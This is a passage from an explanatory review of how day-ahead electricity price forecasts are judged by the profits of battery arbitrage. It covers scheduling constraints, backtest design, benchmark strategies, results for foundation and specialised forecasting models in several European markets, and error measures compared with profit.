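The end-of-day condition stops the operator from counting the sale of energy already in the battery as profit. Mukherjee and Panda require the battery to end the day with the charge it started with, and Hirsch and Ziel require it to end empty. *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation of the Energy Storage* (Prat, Lusby and Pinson, 2025) leaves the final level free in its basic model. Energy left at the end then has no value, so the battery would sell everything it held if prices were positive and there were no operating costs. The starting level also affects the schedule, because a battery that is half full at midnight can sell at the morning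 peak and refill at midday, which the pair rule does not allow. The 2019 study of price-difference forecasts requires equal opening and closing levels and calculates a schedule for each of several starting levels.

Solving the general problem for the eight-hour day gives the three-hour battery a better schedule than the block rule does. The battery can store a third of its capacity each hour. Based on the forecast, the operator charges in hours 1 and 2 and discharges in hours 7 and 8. (Hours 1 and 5 have the same forecast price, and the operator is assumed to choose the earlier one.) The operator leaves the last third empty because filling it would mean buying at 30 EUR/MWh and selling at 50 at best, which doesn't cover the costs. At the real prices, this two-thirds cycle earns 32.32 EUR per MWh of capacity, more than the 30.61 EUR the Oracle earns under the block rule. For this battery,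 requiring a full charge in consecutive hours reduced profit more than the forecast errors did.

Removing the limit on cycles also lets the one-hour Oracle add a small trade, buying in hour 2 and selling in hour 3, which raises its profit from 68.64 to 73.72 EUR. A second cycle is not worthwhile at the forecast prices, so the operator still earns 58.43 EUR, and the capture rate falls from 85% to 79% even though the forecast is unchanged.

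The general problem reduces to the pair rule when a one-hour battery starts and ends the day empty and stores no more than its capacity in total over the day. Any schedule is a mixture of pairs, each with a buying hour and a later selling hour, and its profit is the weighted average of the pairs' profits. No mixture can earn more than the best pair, so the operator puts the whole capacity into that pair, or stays idle if that pair would lose money. To make the cycle compulsory, the researcher requires the total stored to equal the capacity. For a slower battery, the hours within each block must also be consecutive, and it is easier to check the 190 pairs of blocks than to add that condition to the optimisation.

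### When the problem needs integer variables

The last constraint, $u_tv_t=0$, is not linear. Without it, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve very quickly. The usual replacement is a variable $z_t$ that can only be 0 or 1, together with the constraints $u_t\le R\Delta z_t$ and $v_t\le R\Delta(1-z_t)$. The battery can then charge only when $z_t=1$ and discharge only when $z_t=0$. The problem is then a mixed-integer linear program, which can take much longer to solve if there are many periods.

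The operator can often leave out the constraint against charging and discharging at the same time, because doing both wastes electricity and so loses money when the price is positive. When the price is negative, doing both can be profitable. Moving 1 MWh into storage and 1 MWh out in the same hour means buying 1.020 MWh and selling 0.970 MWh. The stored energy doesn't change, and the operator is paid for taking the 0.050 MWh difference. A real battery cannot do this, but a linear program without the constraint will include it whenever it raises the predicted profit.

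Whether it does depends on the operating cost. Mukherjee and Panda prove that the linear program gives a valid schedule as long as every price is above a certain negative limit. In the notation used here, that limit is

$$-\frac{2C}{1/\eta_{\text{ch}}-\eta_{\text{dis}}}.$$

The limit is −461 EUR/MWh for the battery in the eight-hour example. German prices have fallen below that, reaching −500 on 2 July 2023, but very rarely. With the costs and losses Mukherjee and Panda assume for Germany, the limit is only −77 EUR/MWh. With no operating cost, it is zero, so any negative price can cause trouble. Whether trouble occurs depends on the forecast price, because the operator plans the schedule before the real price is known.

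Prat and colleagues show that in their model, which has no operating cost, only the periods with negative prices need integer variables. Even in those periods, the linear program may be correct if the battery charges slowly, because a battery that still has room and is charging at full power gains nothing by discharging at the same time. Doing both becomes profitable when the battery would otherwise fill up before the negative prices end. Mukherjee and Panda solve the linear program first and add integer variables only if the solution charges and discharges in the same period.

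Leaving them out when they are needed can inflate the calculated profit. *GPU-Accelerated Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) tests an artificial 72-hour series of negative prices. The linear program charged and discharged at the same time in 86% of periods and overstated the achievable profit by 80%. Forbidding discharge at negative prices keeps the problem linear, but a battery that started full then earned nothing because it could not discharge to make room for charging.

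Some trading rules also require integer variables, whatever the prices. Hirsch and Ziel limit the number of hours in which the operator may place buy and sell bids, and counting those hours requires a yes-or-no variable for each hour.

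## How are forecasting models compared by profit, and what have comparisons found?

To compare forecasting models, researchers choose a battery and a scheduling rule, then run a backtest in which each model forecasts every day of a past period as if that day had not yet happened. They compare the battery's resulting profits with those of a few simple reference strategies.

### What a fair backtest requires

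The forecasts in a backtest may use only information that existed before the auction closed. They can't use the prices of other hours of the delivery day. They also can't use closing gas and carbon prices from the day of the auction, because those markets close after the electricity auction, so Lipiecki and Weron use closing prices from two days before delivery.

The same restriction applies to a model's settings. Lipiecki and Weron choose the settings of their DDNN, such as the number of neurons, at the start of each year by testing them on the previous year. Weron and Maciejowska are less strict with their probabilistic strategies, which stay idle when the risk of a loss exceeds a threshold. For each method, they report the threshold that earned the most over the test period, although an operator could not have known that threshold in advance.

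Researchers also re-estimate the models as the test moves forward, because a relation between gas and electricity prices that held in 2020 may not hold in 2022. In Lipiecki and Weron's test, the LEAR forecast is the average of four regressions, fitted to the latest 56, 84, 728 and 1,092 days. The regressions fitted to the short windows adapt quickly to a changed market, while those fitted to the long windows give steadier estimates. Lipiecki and Weron retrain the DDNN, a set of four networks, every day on the latest 1,449 days.

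Pretrained foundation models can also leak information if their training data included electricity prices from the test period. Lipiecki and Weron left out one model, PriceFM, because its training data ran to 2024. They cannot fully rule out this leakage for other models trained partly on real time series, but it does not arise for models trained only on artificial data.

Every model must be tested with the same battery, trading rule and days, and the test should cover several years and markets. Serafin and Nitka compared seven ways of choosing the past data for the same ARX model. In Germany, a different one earned the highest total profit in each year from 2021 to 2024. Adding up profits across years only partly solves this problem, because volatile years dominate the sum. The method with the highest four-year total in Germany earned 58,282 EUR, of which 43% came from 2022 and only 9% from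 2021. It beat the runner-up by 115 EUR.

### Reference strategies

The Oracle's profit is an upper limit that no real forecaster can reach, because nobody sees the other participants' orders before the auction. A capture rate of 90% may therefore be close to the best possible. Researchers also need a lower reference to judge how much of that 90% is due to the forecast.

The simplest lower reference is a fixed schedule, such as Weron and Maciejowska's, which charges the battery at 4 a.m. and discharges it at 8 p.m. because prices are typically lowest and highest at those hours.

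Another option is to repeat the prices of a past day. An operator bidding for tomorrow already knows today's prices and could repeat those, but on a Sunday this means using weekend prices to plan for a working day. Hirsch and Ziel instead base their naive forecast on the prices from the same weekday a week earlier. In Germany, from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023, this forecast had an MAE of 34.49 EUR/MWh, compared with 14.74 for their best models.

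A forecast that repeats last week's prices also repeats the effects of last week's weather. Hirsch and Ziel measured how well the models predicted each hour's price rank within the day, using the Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities where lower is better. The repeated week scored 0.99, worse than the 0.96 from giving every rank the same probability, which requires no information about prices. A forecast that drew past days at random scored 0.93, although its MAE was twice that of the repeated week.

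A 30-day moving average forecasts tomorrow's 8 p.m. price as the mean of the last 30 prices at 8 p.m. Averaging removes much of the weather's effect on prices and keeps the usual daily pattern. The method needs no fitting, and because it adjusts as the seasons change, it is a harder benchmark to beat than a fixed schedule.

### The Sharpe ratio

Total profit and profit per trade do not show how much the profit varies from day to day. Serafin and Nitka therefore also report the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance:

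$$\text{Sharpe ratio}=\frac{\text{average profit}}{\text{standard deviation of profit}}.$$

Suppose a battery earns 40, 50, 60 and 50 EUR on four days with forecast A, and −10, 130, 20 and 80 EUR with forecast B. B earns more on average, 55 EUR compared with 50. But the standard deviation is 7.1 EUR for A and 54.1 EUR for B, so A has a Sharpe ratio of 7.1 and B only 1.0. An owner who has to make regular loan payments might prefer A.

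Studies calculate the Sharpe ratio differently. Serafin and Nitka leave out days on which the battery does not trade, while Hirsch and Ziel include all days. If a battery earns 60 and 40 EUR on two days and stays idle on two others, the first method gives a ratio of 5.0 and the second gives 0.96. A ratio that leaves out idle days can be based on very few trades. In Spain in 2021, Serafin and Nitka's simplest method had a ratio of 0.51 but traded on only about 20 days and earned 439 EUR, while a competing method with a ratio of 0.40 earned 605 EUR on 31 days.

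The ratio also counts unusually good days as risk, a weakness that matters for batteries. If forecast A had earned 250 EUR instead of 50 on the last day, its Sharpe ratio would have fallen from 7.1 to 1.2, even though the owner would have been 200 EUR better off. Lipiecki and Weron found that daily battery profits are strongly skewed, with a long tail of very profitable days. The 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues lists alternatives, including the Sortino ratio, which counts only downside variation.

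A poor forecast can also have a high Sharpe ratio. When Hirsch and Ziel scheduled the battery to avoid risk, the forecast made by drawing past days at random had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios, although it had the largest errors of all their models. They attribute this to the forecast's vagueness, which leads to very cautious bids with small but steady profits.

### Eleven models in Germany, Poland and Spain

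Lipiecki and Weron's backtest covers all 1,826 days from 2021 to 2025. They compare two models designed for electricity prices, LEAR and a DDNN, with nine variants of foundation models that they did not train further on electricity prices. The foundation models are Chronos-2 (Amazon), Moirai-2 (Salesforce) and TimesFM-2.5 (Google), which are built for time series, and TabPFN (Prior Labs) and Mitra (Amazon), which are built for tables.

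For each hour, the table models TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3 receive a table of 1,449 past days, with each day's inputs and the price that followed, plus the inputs for tomorrow. The inputs include recent prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, and the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon allowances. The models then produce a distribution for tomorrow's price in a single step, without changing their weights. TabPFN-TS-3 adds features suited to time series. Moirai-2 cannot use outside information such as demand forecasts or fuel prices, so it uses only the electricity prices of the past 364 days.

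The one-hour battery uses unlimited bids and, as before, trades only when the forecast profit after costs is positive. The table gives the results for Germany, with errors in EUR/MWh and profits as five-year totals in EUR.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | CRPS | Profit | Capture rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 22.74 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 92.5% |
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 22.59 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 91.9% |
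| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 | 22.65 | 9.55 | 131,708 | 91.8% |
| DDNN | 14.58 | 24.96 | 10.70 | 130,434 | 90.9% |
| Chronos-2-synth | 15.77 | 27.07 | 11.53 | 130,337 | 90.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 27.00 | 11.80 | 129,689 | 90.4% |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 26.67 | 12.23 | 128,843 | 89.8% |
| Chronos-2-small | 17.39 | 28.50 | 12.65 | 127,636 | 89.0% |
| Mitra | 15.69 | 25.69 | 12.08 | 126,564 | 88.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 31.32 | 14.26 | 124,305 | 86.6% |
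| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 35.79 | 16.20 | 121,823 | 84.9% |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 143,474 | 100% |

The results for Poland and Spain follow in the same units.

| Model | Poland: MAE | Profit | Capture rate | Spain: MAE | Profit | Capture rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 13.30 | 106,060 | 85.9% | 11.47 | 64,595 | 83.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 13.25 | 106,685 | 86.4% | 11.18 | 64,261 | 82.9% |
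| TabPFN-2 | 13.47 | 105,757 | 85.7% | 11.01 | 64,477 | 83.1% |
| DDNN | 14.97 | 104,132 | 84.4% | 12.66 | 63,183 | 81.5% |
| Chronos-2-synth | 14.61 | 106,119 | 86.0% | 13.23 | 62,446 | 80.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 14.76 | 104,839 | 84.9% | 12.94 | 62,871 | 81.1% |
| LEAR | 14.86 | 102,967 | 83.4% | 13.33 | 62,661 | 80.8% |
| Chronos-2-small | 15.10 | 104,639 | 84.8% | 13.78 | 61,300 | 79.0% |
| Mitra | 14.78 | 103,158 | 83.6% | 12.64 | 61,901 | 79.8% |
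| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.82 | 99,631 | 80.7% | 13.88 | 59,706 | 77.0% |
| Moirai-2 | 18.21 | 100,886 | 81.7% | 15.33 | 60,600 | 78.1% |
| Oracle | 0 | 123,439 | 100% | 0 | 77,558 | 100% |

In every country, a TabPFN model earned the most and the three TabPFN models had the smallest errors. Pretraining alone did not guarantee higher profit, since Moirai-2 and TimesFM-2.5 earned less than both specialised models in all three markets. In Germany, LEAR, a set of regressions, earned more than four of the nine foundation models. When orders had price limits, the ranking depended on how strict the limits were, and the DDNN often came first.

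Leakage of test data into training probably does not explain which models did best. TabPFN's developers trained it only on artificial data. Amazon did the same with Chronos-2-synth, which earned more than the standard Chronos-2 in Germany and Poland and slightly less in Spain. Still, an operator could not have earned TabPFN-3's profits at the time, because the model came out in May 2026, after the test period had ended.

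Capture rates were lower in Spain even though nearly every model had a lower MAE there than in Germany or Poland, so Spanish prices are not necessarily harder to predict. The Spanish Oracle earned only 42 EUR a day, compared with 79 EUR in Germany, which means that a mistake of a given size in euros takes a larger share of the profit.

### Why profits differ less than errors

In Germany, the MAE of Moirai-2 was 73% higher than that of TabPFN-3, yet the battery earned only 8% less using Moirai-2's forecasts. One reason is that many large errors, such as one that shifts all 24 prices by the same amount, do not affect the schedule. Another is that choosing the wrong hour often costs little, because prices near the daily peak tend to be similar. If the evening hours clear at 104, 110 and 106 EUR/MWh, an operator who misses the best hour loses 4 or 6 EUR/MWh, while the difference between the buying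 and selling prices may be 80 or more.

Prices also follow a regular enough daily pattern that even a weak forecast identifies the evening peak and one of the cheap periods on most days. The battery earns the profit from trading between these periods whichever model it uses, so the models differ only in how much additional profit they produce.

Comparing error with profit exaggerates the contrast, because error is measured relative to a perfect forecast and profit relative to an idle battery. Regret, the Oracle's profit minus the profit earned with the forecast, is the profit measure that corresponds to error. In Germany, the regret over five years was 11,555 EUR with TabPFN-3 and 21,651 EUR with Moirai-2. The table compares Moirai-2 with TabPFN-3 on error, profit and regret.

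| Moirai-2 relative to TabPFN-3 | MAE | Profit | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | +73% | −8% | +87% |
| Poland | +37% | −5% | +35% |
| Spain | +37% | −6% | +28% |

The gap in regret between these two models is about as wide as the gap in their errors. So the percentage differences in profit are small largely because profit includes the income that every model earns. Regret does not track error this closely for every pair of models. In Germany, the DDNN had a 16% higher MAE than TabPFN-3 and 13% more regret, but Mitra had 16% more regret than LEAR despite a slightly lower MAE.

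The difference in euros matters most to a battery owner. Trading on TabPFN-3's forecasts earned 10,096 EUR more over five years than trading on Moirai-2's, or about 5.50 EUR a day per MWh of capacity. For a 100 MWh battery, that would be roughly 200,000 EUR a year if its orders did not move the price. Replacing the DDNN with TabPFN-3 would have added only about 0.80 EUR a day per MWh of capacity. Lipiecki and Weron warn against reading much into the exact order of closely related models, and these figures alone don't show whether gaps of this size are more than luck.

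### Five simpler methods in Sardinia

*A Comparative Analysis of Price Forecasting Methods for Maximizing Battery Storage Profits* (2025) tests forecasting methods that use only past prices and the calendar. The data are day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024 for Sardinia, one of Italy's bidding zones. The battery holds 4 MWh, has a power of 1 MW, and can run as many cycles as the schedule allows, usually about two a day.

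One of the five methods is the 30-day moving average. ARIMA predicts a price from recent prices and recent forecast errors, and SARIMA adds a weekly pattern. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) splits the price history into a trend, repeating patterns and noise, then discards the noise and extends the rest into the future.

| Method | Average capture rate |
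|---|---:|
| SSA | 98% |
| 30-day moving average | 90.5% |
| ARIMA and SARIMA, one specification for all hours | 89–90% |
| Random forest, one model for all hours | 86.9% |
| Random forest, 24 separate models | 74.7% |

Only SSA beat the moving average. The 24 separate forests did worst, even though their RMSE was more than 40% lower than the single forest's. The study's explanation is that their errors are unrelated from one hour to the next, so small errors can reverse the predicted order of prices. The battery also traded more with their forecasts, about 2.25 cycles a day. Refitting the single forest daily instead of yearly raised its five-year profit by at most 1.8%. Doubling the battery's power hardly changed the ranking.

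The 98% for SSA needs confirmation. Lipiecki and Weron's best result was 92.5%, with a model that also used forecasts of demand, wind and sun. The two batteries and markets differ too much for a direct comparison, but SSA can be compared with the moving average and ARIMA, which were given the same Sardinian test and much the same price history. The next day's weather affects the order of its prices, so past prices alone seem unlikely to predict that order so precisely.

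The study states that SSA used prices only up to the day before bidding. But it chose two settings for SSA by searching 504 combinations for the smallest forecast error, and it does not state which years it used for the search. If these included the test years, SSA had an advantage that no operator could have had. That advantage might not explain SSA's whole lead, but repeating the test with settings chosen beforehand would show how much of the lead remains.

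The study's description also leaves unclear which prices the single random forest received as input. One input is the price of the preceding hour, which for 23 of the 24 hours comes from the same auction as the price being predicted. If the study had used real prices for this input, the forest should have been very accurate, but its RMSE was far higher than that of the separate forests. The study may therefore have used the forest's own predictions instead.

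The simulation also leaves out energy losses and trading fees, and its operating cost is close to zero, so the battery can profit from tiny price differences that a real operator would ignore. The study uses published cost estimates and the number of cycles to argue that realistic costs would not change the ranking, which is plausible for methods that cycle equally often. Realistic costs would probably lower the capture rates, however. The restriction to one zone is less serious within Italy, since in 2024 Sardinia had the same price as the neighbouring Centre-South zone in 95% of hours.

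### A much larger loss when ageing costs count

In *The impact of electricity price forecasting on the optimal day-ahead dispatch*, Tadayon, Detering and colleagues (2025) found a much wider revenue gap between forecasts and perfect foresight. They used several models to predict day-ahead prices from past days' prices, and a mixed-integer linear program to schedule the battery. The battery earned 28.27% less revenue than with perfect foresight when the schedule ignored the cost of battery ageing, and 84.84% less when it included that cost.

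Deducting a cost from both incomes is enough to lower the capture rate, as in the German results for 2020, so the larger loss does not mean that the forecasts became three times worse. If the Oracle earned 100 EUR and the battery using the forecast earned 71.73 EUR, the loss relative to the Oracle would be about 28%. Ageing costs of 66.70 EUR each would leave them with 33.30 and 5.03 EUR, a loss of about 85%. In an actual schedule, ageing costs also change which trades go ahead, so errors in the size of the price differences matter more.

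The two percentages do not separate these effects or show how much the choice of model mattered. The forecasts also lacked information about expected demand, wind or sun. Even the smaller loss, 28%, is larger than the loss with any of Lipiecki and Weron's models, including Moirai-2, which also uses only past prices. But the studies do not share the same market, period and battery, so the difference may not be due to the forecasts.

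### How much does the forecast itself contribute?

The table compares a battery on Weron and Maciejowska's fixed schedule with one that also trades every day but chooses its hours using an ARX forecast. It covers Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. The profits are three-year totals in EUR for a 1 MWh battery, calculated from the capture rates and rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Market and operating cost per cycle | Fixed hours | ARX forecast | Oracle |
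|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany, no cost | 53,600 | 96,900 | 107,300 |
| Germany, 40 EUR | 9,700 | 53,100 | 66,100 |
| Spain, no cost | 6,700 | 53,800 | 61,500 |
| Spain, 40 EUR | −37,100 | 9,900 | 24,700 |

Without operating costs, the fixed schedule captured 49.9% of the Oracle's profit in Germany and 11.0% in Spain. Using the forecast raised these shares to about 90% and 87%. It added about 43,000 EUR in Germany and 47,000 EUR in Spain, or roughly 40 EUR a day in each. The operating cost does not change these gains because both batteries trade every day.

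The ARX forecast also made bad days much less frequent. Without operating costs, the battery on the fixed schedule lost more than 13.63 EUR on 5% of days in Germany and more than 51.05 EUR on 5% of days in Spain. With the forecast, it earned at least 12.10 EUR on 95% of days in Germany and at least 3.59 EUR on 95% of days in Spain.

However, charging at 4 a.m. is a weak benchmark for these years. Solar power lowers midday prices, and an operator could see that pattern in last month's data without a forecasting model. The Sardinian moving average uses past prices in this way and captured 90.5% of the possible profit. Neither study tested both rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap the moving average would have closed in Germany or Spain.

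Moirai-2, which uses only past prices, captured 84.9% of the Oracle's profit in Germany, 81.7% in Poland and 78.1% in Spain with Lipiecki and Weron's battery. The best models, which also used forecasts of demand and renewable output, captured 5 to 8 percentage points more. This suggests that most of the profit comes from the recurring daily pattern of prices, and that better forecasts add a fairly small amount. The comparison is only a rough indication, because Moirai-2 is a neural network rather than a naive rule, and it differs from TabPFN in more than its inputs.

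To measure a model's share of that remainder, a researcher can compare its profit $\pi_{\text{model}}$ with the profit of a naive rule, $\pi_{\text{naive}}$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{model}}-\pi_{\text{naive}}}{\pi_{\text{Oracle}}-\pi_{\text{naive}}}.$$

The result is 1 for the Oracle, 0 for a model that matches the naive rule and negative for one that does worse. The ARX forecast scores 0.81 in Germany and 0.86 in Spain when compared with fixed hours and without operating costs. The single random forest scores about −0.4 against the moving average in Sardinia, even though its capture rate is 87%. A capture rate near 90% can therefore result from a good forecast or from a predictable daily pattern, and distinguishing the two requires a backtest with a strong naive rule.

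## Do smaller forecast errors bring higher profits?

Smaller errors do not necessarily bring higher profits, because a forecast affects the battery's income only through the hours the operator chooses for charging and discharging. MAE and RMSE count the errors in all hours, whether or not they change that choice.

### Harmless large errors and expensive small ones

Suppose a forecaster adds the same amount $k$ to the forecast for every hour. For a battery that charges in hour $b$ and discharges in hour $s$, the predicted profit $\hat\pi_{b,s}$ becomes

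$$\eta_{\text{dis}}(\hat P_s+k)-\frac{\hat P_b+k}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}-2C=\hat\pi_{b,s}-k\left(\frac{1}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}-\eta_{\text{dis}}\right).$$

The term after the minus sign on the right does not contain $b$ or $s$, so every pair of hours loses the same predicted profit, about $0.05k$ at efficiencies of 98% and 97%, and the best pair stays the best. If the forecast was perfect at first, its MAE rises from 0 to $|k|$, but a battery that must trade every day still earns the Oracle's profit. Multiplying all the forecast prices by the same positive number does not change the best pair either.

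Now suppose the real price is 110 EUR/MWh at 7 p.m., the highest of the day, and 90 at 8 p.m. A forecast puts these two prices at 99 and 101 but is exactly right for the other 22 hours, so its MAE is only 0.92 EUR/MWh. The operator sells at 8 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. and earns 19.40 EUR less per MWh.

Small errors do limit the damage. Let $b^*$ and $s^*$ be the Oracle's hours, $\hat b$ and $\hat s$ the operator's, and $e_h=P_h-\hat P_h$ the error in hour $h$. The operator chose $\hat b$ and $\hat s$ because their predicted profit was at least as high as that of the Oracle's pair. Any regret must therefore come from errors in those hours, which gives

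$$\text{regret}\le\eta_{\text{dis}}\left(|e_{s^*}|+|e_{\hat s}|\right)+\frac{|e_{b^*}|+|e_{\hat b}|}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}.$$

In the example, the limit is 21.34 EUR, not far above the actual loss. But the limit depends on at most four hours, while the MAE averages over 24, so a forecaster can lower the MAE a great deal by improving hours in which the battery would never trade.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) argues for MAE over RMSE because, in most electricity trading, profits and costs depend linearly on prices and on forecast errors. A battery's income is linear in the real prices of the hours it trades in, but not in forecast errors. An error doesn't change the income until it reverses the price order of two hours, and then the operator loses the whole difference between their real prices.

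Maciejowska and colleagues illustrate the point with two forecasts that both have an MAE of 9 and an RMSE of 10 EUR/MWh. The battery earns 24.68 EUR with one and 0.16 EUR with the other. The profitable forecast misses in the same direction all day, so it runs roughly parallel to the real price curve. The unprofitable forecast's errors vary much more from hour to hour and distort the curve. A single pair proves only that this can happen, so the 2025 study also examined how errors and profits are related across a large pool of forecasts.

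### How the study built 192 forecasts

The pool contains ARX, NARX and LEAR models. Each NARX forecast is the average of forecasts from ten neural networks, each with a single layer of five neurons. LEAR can use 72 past prices, while ARX uses three for the same hour.

Each type of model comes in eight versions, which result from three choices:

- The model forecasts hourly prices directly, or it forecasts the day's average price and each hour's deviation from it separately.
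- It uses the data as they are, or after a transformation that compresses price spikes.
- It has separate coefficients for each hour, or one pooled set for all 24 hours.

The study fitted every version to seven lengths of history, from 56 to 1,460 days, and included the average of the seven resulting forecasts as an eighth. That makes 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 forecasts in all.

The data are German prices from January 2016 onwards, with 2020 to 2024 as the test period. The table shows the average daily profits of the study's two 3 MWh batteries in EUR per MWh of capacity, after losses and operating cost.

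| Battery and year | Oracle | Best forecast | Mean | Worst forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-hour, 2020 | 6.23 | 4.32 | 3.38 | 0.45 |
| One-hour, 2021 | 47.43 | 43.57 | 40.62 | 33.63 |
| One-hour, 2022 | 143.18 | 134.05 | 129.45 | 115.52 |
| One-hour, 2023 | 65.44 | 60.22 | 58.31 | 52.32 |
| One-hour, 2024 | 109.05 | 102.57 | 94.37 | 83.38 |
| Three-hour, 2020 | 1.70 | 0.67 | 0.24 | −1.73 |
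| Three-hour, 2021 | 38.38 | 35.97 | 34.40 | 31.59 |
| Three-hour, 2022 | 122.98 | 117.25 | 114.91 | 107.89 |
| Three-hour, 2023 | 52.91 | 50.29 | 48.81 | 45.25 |
| Three-hour, 2024 | 86.33 | 81.00 | 77.56 | 71.74 |

In 2024, the one-hour battery earned 19.19 EUR per MWh per day more with the best forecast than with the worst, a difference of 23%. For a 100 MWh battery, that comes to about 700,000 EUR over the year, assuming its orders did not move the price. The gap was about half as large for the three-hour battery, at 9.26 EUR.

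An operator who picked a forecast at random could expect to earn the mean profit, so the mean is a more realistic baseline for the best forecast. In 2024, the best forecast earned 8.20 EUR a day more than the mean. No operator could have known in advance which forecast would be best, so how much of this gain an operator can get depends on whether some measure of quality identifies the good forecasts.

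### Measuring the shape of the day

Besides MAE and RMSE, Maciejowska and colleagues use four measures that are meant to reflect what the battery needs.

**Cov-e** describes how the errors of the 24 hours vary together. If $\mathbf e_d$ is the row of 24 errors on day $d$, then

$$\text{Cov-e}=\log\det\hat\Sigma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathbf e_d^{\top}\mathbf e_d.$$

A lower Cov-e is better. Suppose a forecast covers only two hours, with errors that average zero and an RMSE of 10 EUR/MWh in each. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the determinant is 10,000 and Cov-e is 9.21. If they have a correlation of 0.9, so that the forecast is usually too high or too low in both hours at once, the determinant is 1,900 and Cov-e falls to 7.55. The battery benefits because the typical error in the price difference also falls, from 14.1 to 4.5 EUR/MWh.

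However, the determinant is the same whether the correlation is positive or negative. At −0.9, Cov-e is again 7.55, although the typical error in the price difference is now 19.5 EUR/MWh. Such a negative correlation is probably rare in practice, because whatever makes a forecast too high at 6 p.m. tends to make it too high at 7 p.m. too.

**Corr-f** is the average daily rank correlation between forecast and real prices:

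$$\text{Corr-f}=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\rho_S\left(P_d,\hat P_d\right).$$

Here $P_d$ and $\hat P_d$ are the day's 24 real prices and 24 forecast prices, and $\rho_S$ is the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between their ranks within the day. It equals 1 if the forecast puts all the hours in the right order by price and −1 if it reverses that order. Adding a constant to the forecast doesn't change the correlation.

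The other two measures look only at the day's extremes. Let $h_d^{\min}$ and $h_d^{\max}$ be the hours with the lowest and highest real prices, and $\hat h_d^{\min}$ and $\hat h_d^{\max}$ the hours with the lowest and highest forecasts. **MHD**, the min-max hour deviation, is the distance in time:

$$\text{MHD}=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\left|h_d^{\min}-\hat h_d^{\min}\right|+\left|h_d^{\max}-\hat h_d^{\max}\right|\right).$$

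**MPD**, the min-max price deviation, is the difference between the real prices in those hours:

$$\text{MPD}=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\left|P_{d,h_d^{\min}}-P_{d,\hat h_d^{\min}}\right|+\left|P_{d,h_d^{\max}}-P_{d,\hat h_d^{\max}}\right|\right).$$

In the earlier eight-hour example, the forecast and real prices were both highest in hour 7, but the forecast price was lowest in hour 2 and the real price was lowest in hour 4, so the MHD is 2 hours. The real prices in hours 2 and 4 were 15 and 5 EUR/MWh, so the MPD is 10 EUR/MWh. The Corr-f is 0.84 and the MAE is 13.1 EUR/MWh.

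The study's own pair of forecasts shows why MHD can mislead. The profitable forecast has an MHD of 6.5 and the unprofitable one only 1.5, so the better forecast for the battery was much further off in time. But prices in its hours were almost as good as the day's extremes, with an MPD of 0.91 compared with 13.50. (These figures seem to be averages of the two deviations instead of sums. Whole hours on a single day cannot add up to 6.5, and the profits differ by about twice as much as the MPDs.)

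A forecast can be perfect on Corr-f, MHD and MPD and still lead the operator to miss the best trade. For example, the real prices over four hours might be 30, 60, 10 and 35 EUR/MWh, and the forecast prices 30, 40, 10 and 35. The forecast ranks the prices correctly and places the highest and lowest in the right hours. But the highest price comes before the lowest, so the battery cannot trade between them. The operator must choose between charging in hour 1 to sell in hour 2 and charging in hour 3 to sell in hour 4. Based on the forecast, the operator chooses hours 3 and 4 and earns 3.84 EUR per MWh less than with hours 1 and 2.

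### Which measures went with profit

Maciejowska and colleagues ranked the forecasts by each measure and by average profit, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure's ranking and the profit ranking. A correlation of −1 would mean that the forecast with the smallest error earned the most, the next smallest the second most, and so on. For Corr-f, where higher is better, the ideal is +1.

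| Measure | ARX, one-hour | NARX, one-hour | LEAR, one-hour | All 192, one-hour | All 192, three-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMSE | −0.401 | −0.277 | −0.060 | −0.169 | −0.347 |
| MAE | −0.378 | −0.377 | −0.002 | −0.172 | −0.372 |
| Cov-e | −0.728 | −0.861 | −0.739 | −0.780 | −0.641 |
| Corr-f | 0.896 | 0.843 | 0.865 | 0.802 | 0.886 |
| MHD | −0.820 | −0.791 | −0.794 | −0.755 | −0.835 |
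| MPD | −0.969 | −0.965 | −0.962 | −0.964 | −0.897 |

These coefficients come from the 2025 preprint, but the minus sign on the MHD value for LEAR has been added here. The preprint omits it, although according to its text every correlation except those for Corr-f is negative. The preprint also describes the same coefficients both as values for the whole test period and as averages over rolling 365-day windows. Maciejowska and colleagues published a revised version in *Energy Conversion and Management* in 2026. Its abstract gives no coefficients but also concludes that MAE and RMSE are only weakly related to battery income, and that measures of error dispersion and of the daily price pattern reflect it better.

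With the one-hour battery, MAE was of little use for choosing among the 192 forecasts and of no use for choosing among the LEAR forecasts. RMSE was no more useful, so the old debate over which to prefer hardly matters here. Both were somewhat more useful with the three-hour battery, whose profit depends on more hours of the day.

Differences between the model types partly explain this. The NARX forecasts had the smallest errors, but their profits were similar to those of the other models and sometimes lower. The LEAR forecasts had larger errors but ranked the hours by price more accurately.

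The results for the pooled models also suggest that smaller errors don't always bring higher profits, though the study's accounts of them conflict. In slides from 2025, Maciejowska and colleagues report that pooling raised the MAE and RMSE of the ARX and LEAR forecasts but brought the highest profits with all three model types. The preprint describes pooled forecasts as both accurate and profitable. If the slides are right, the result resembles the one from Sardinia, where 24 separate random forests earned less than a single forest despite their lower RMSE. In both cases, this is probably because separate models make unrelated errors, whereas a bad estimate in a single set of coefficients tends to shift the forecasts for all hours together.

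### How solar power changed the result

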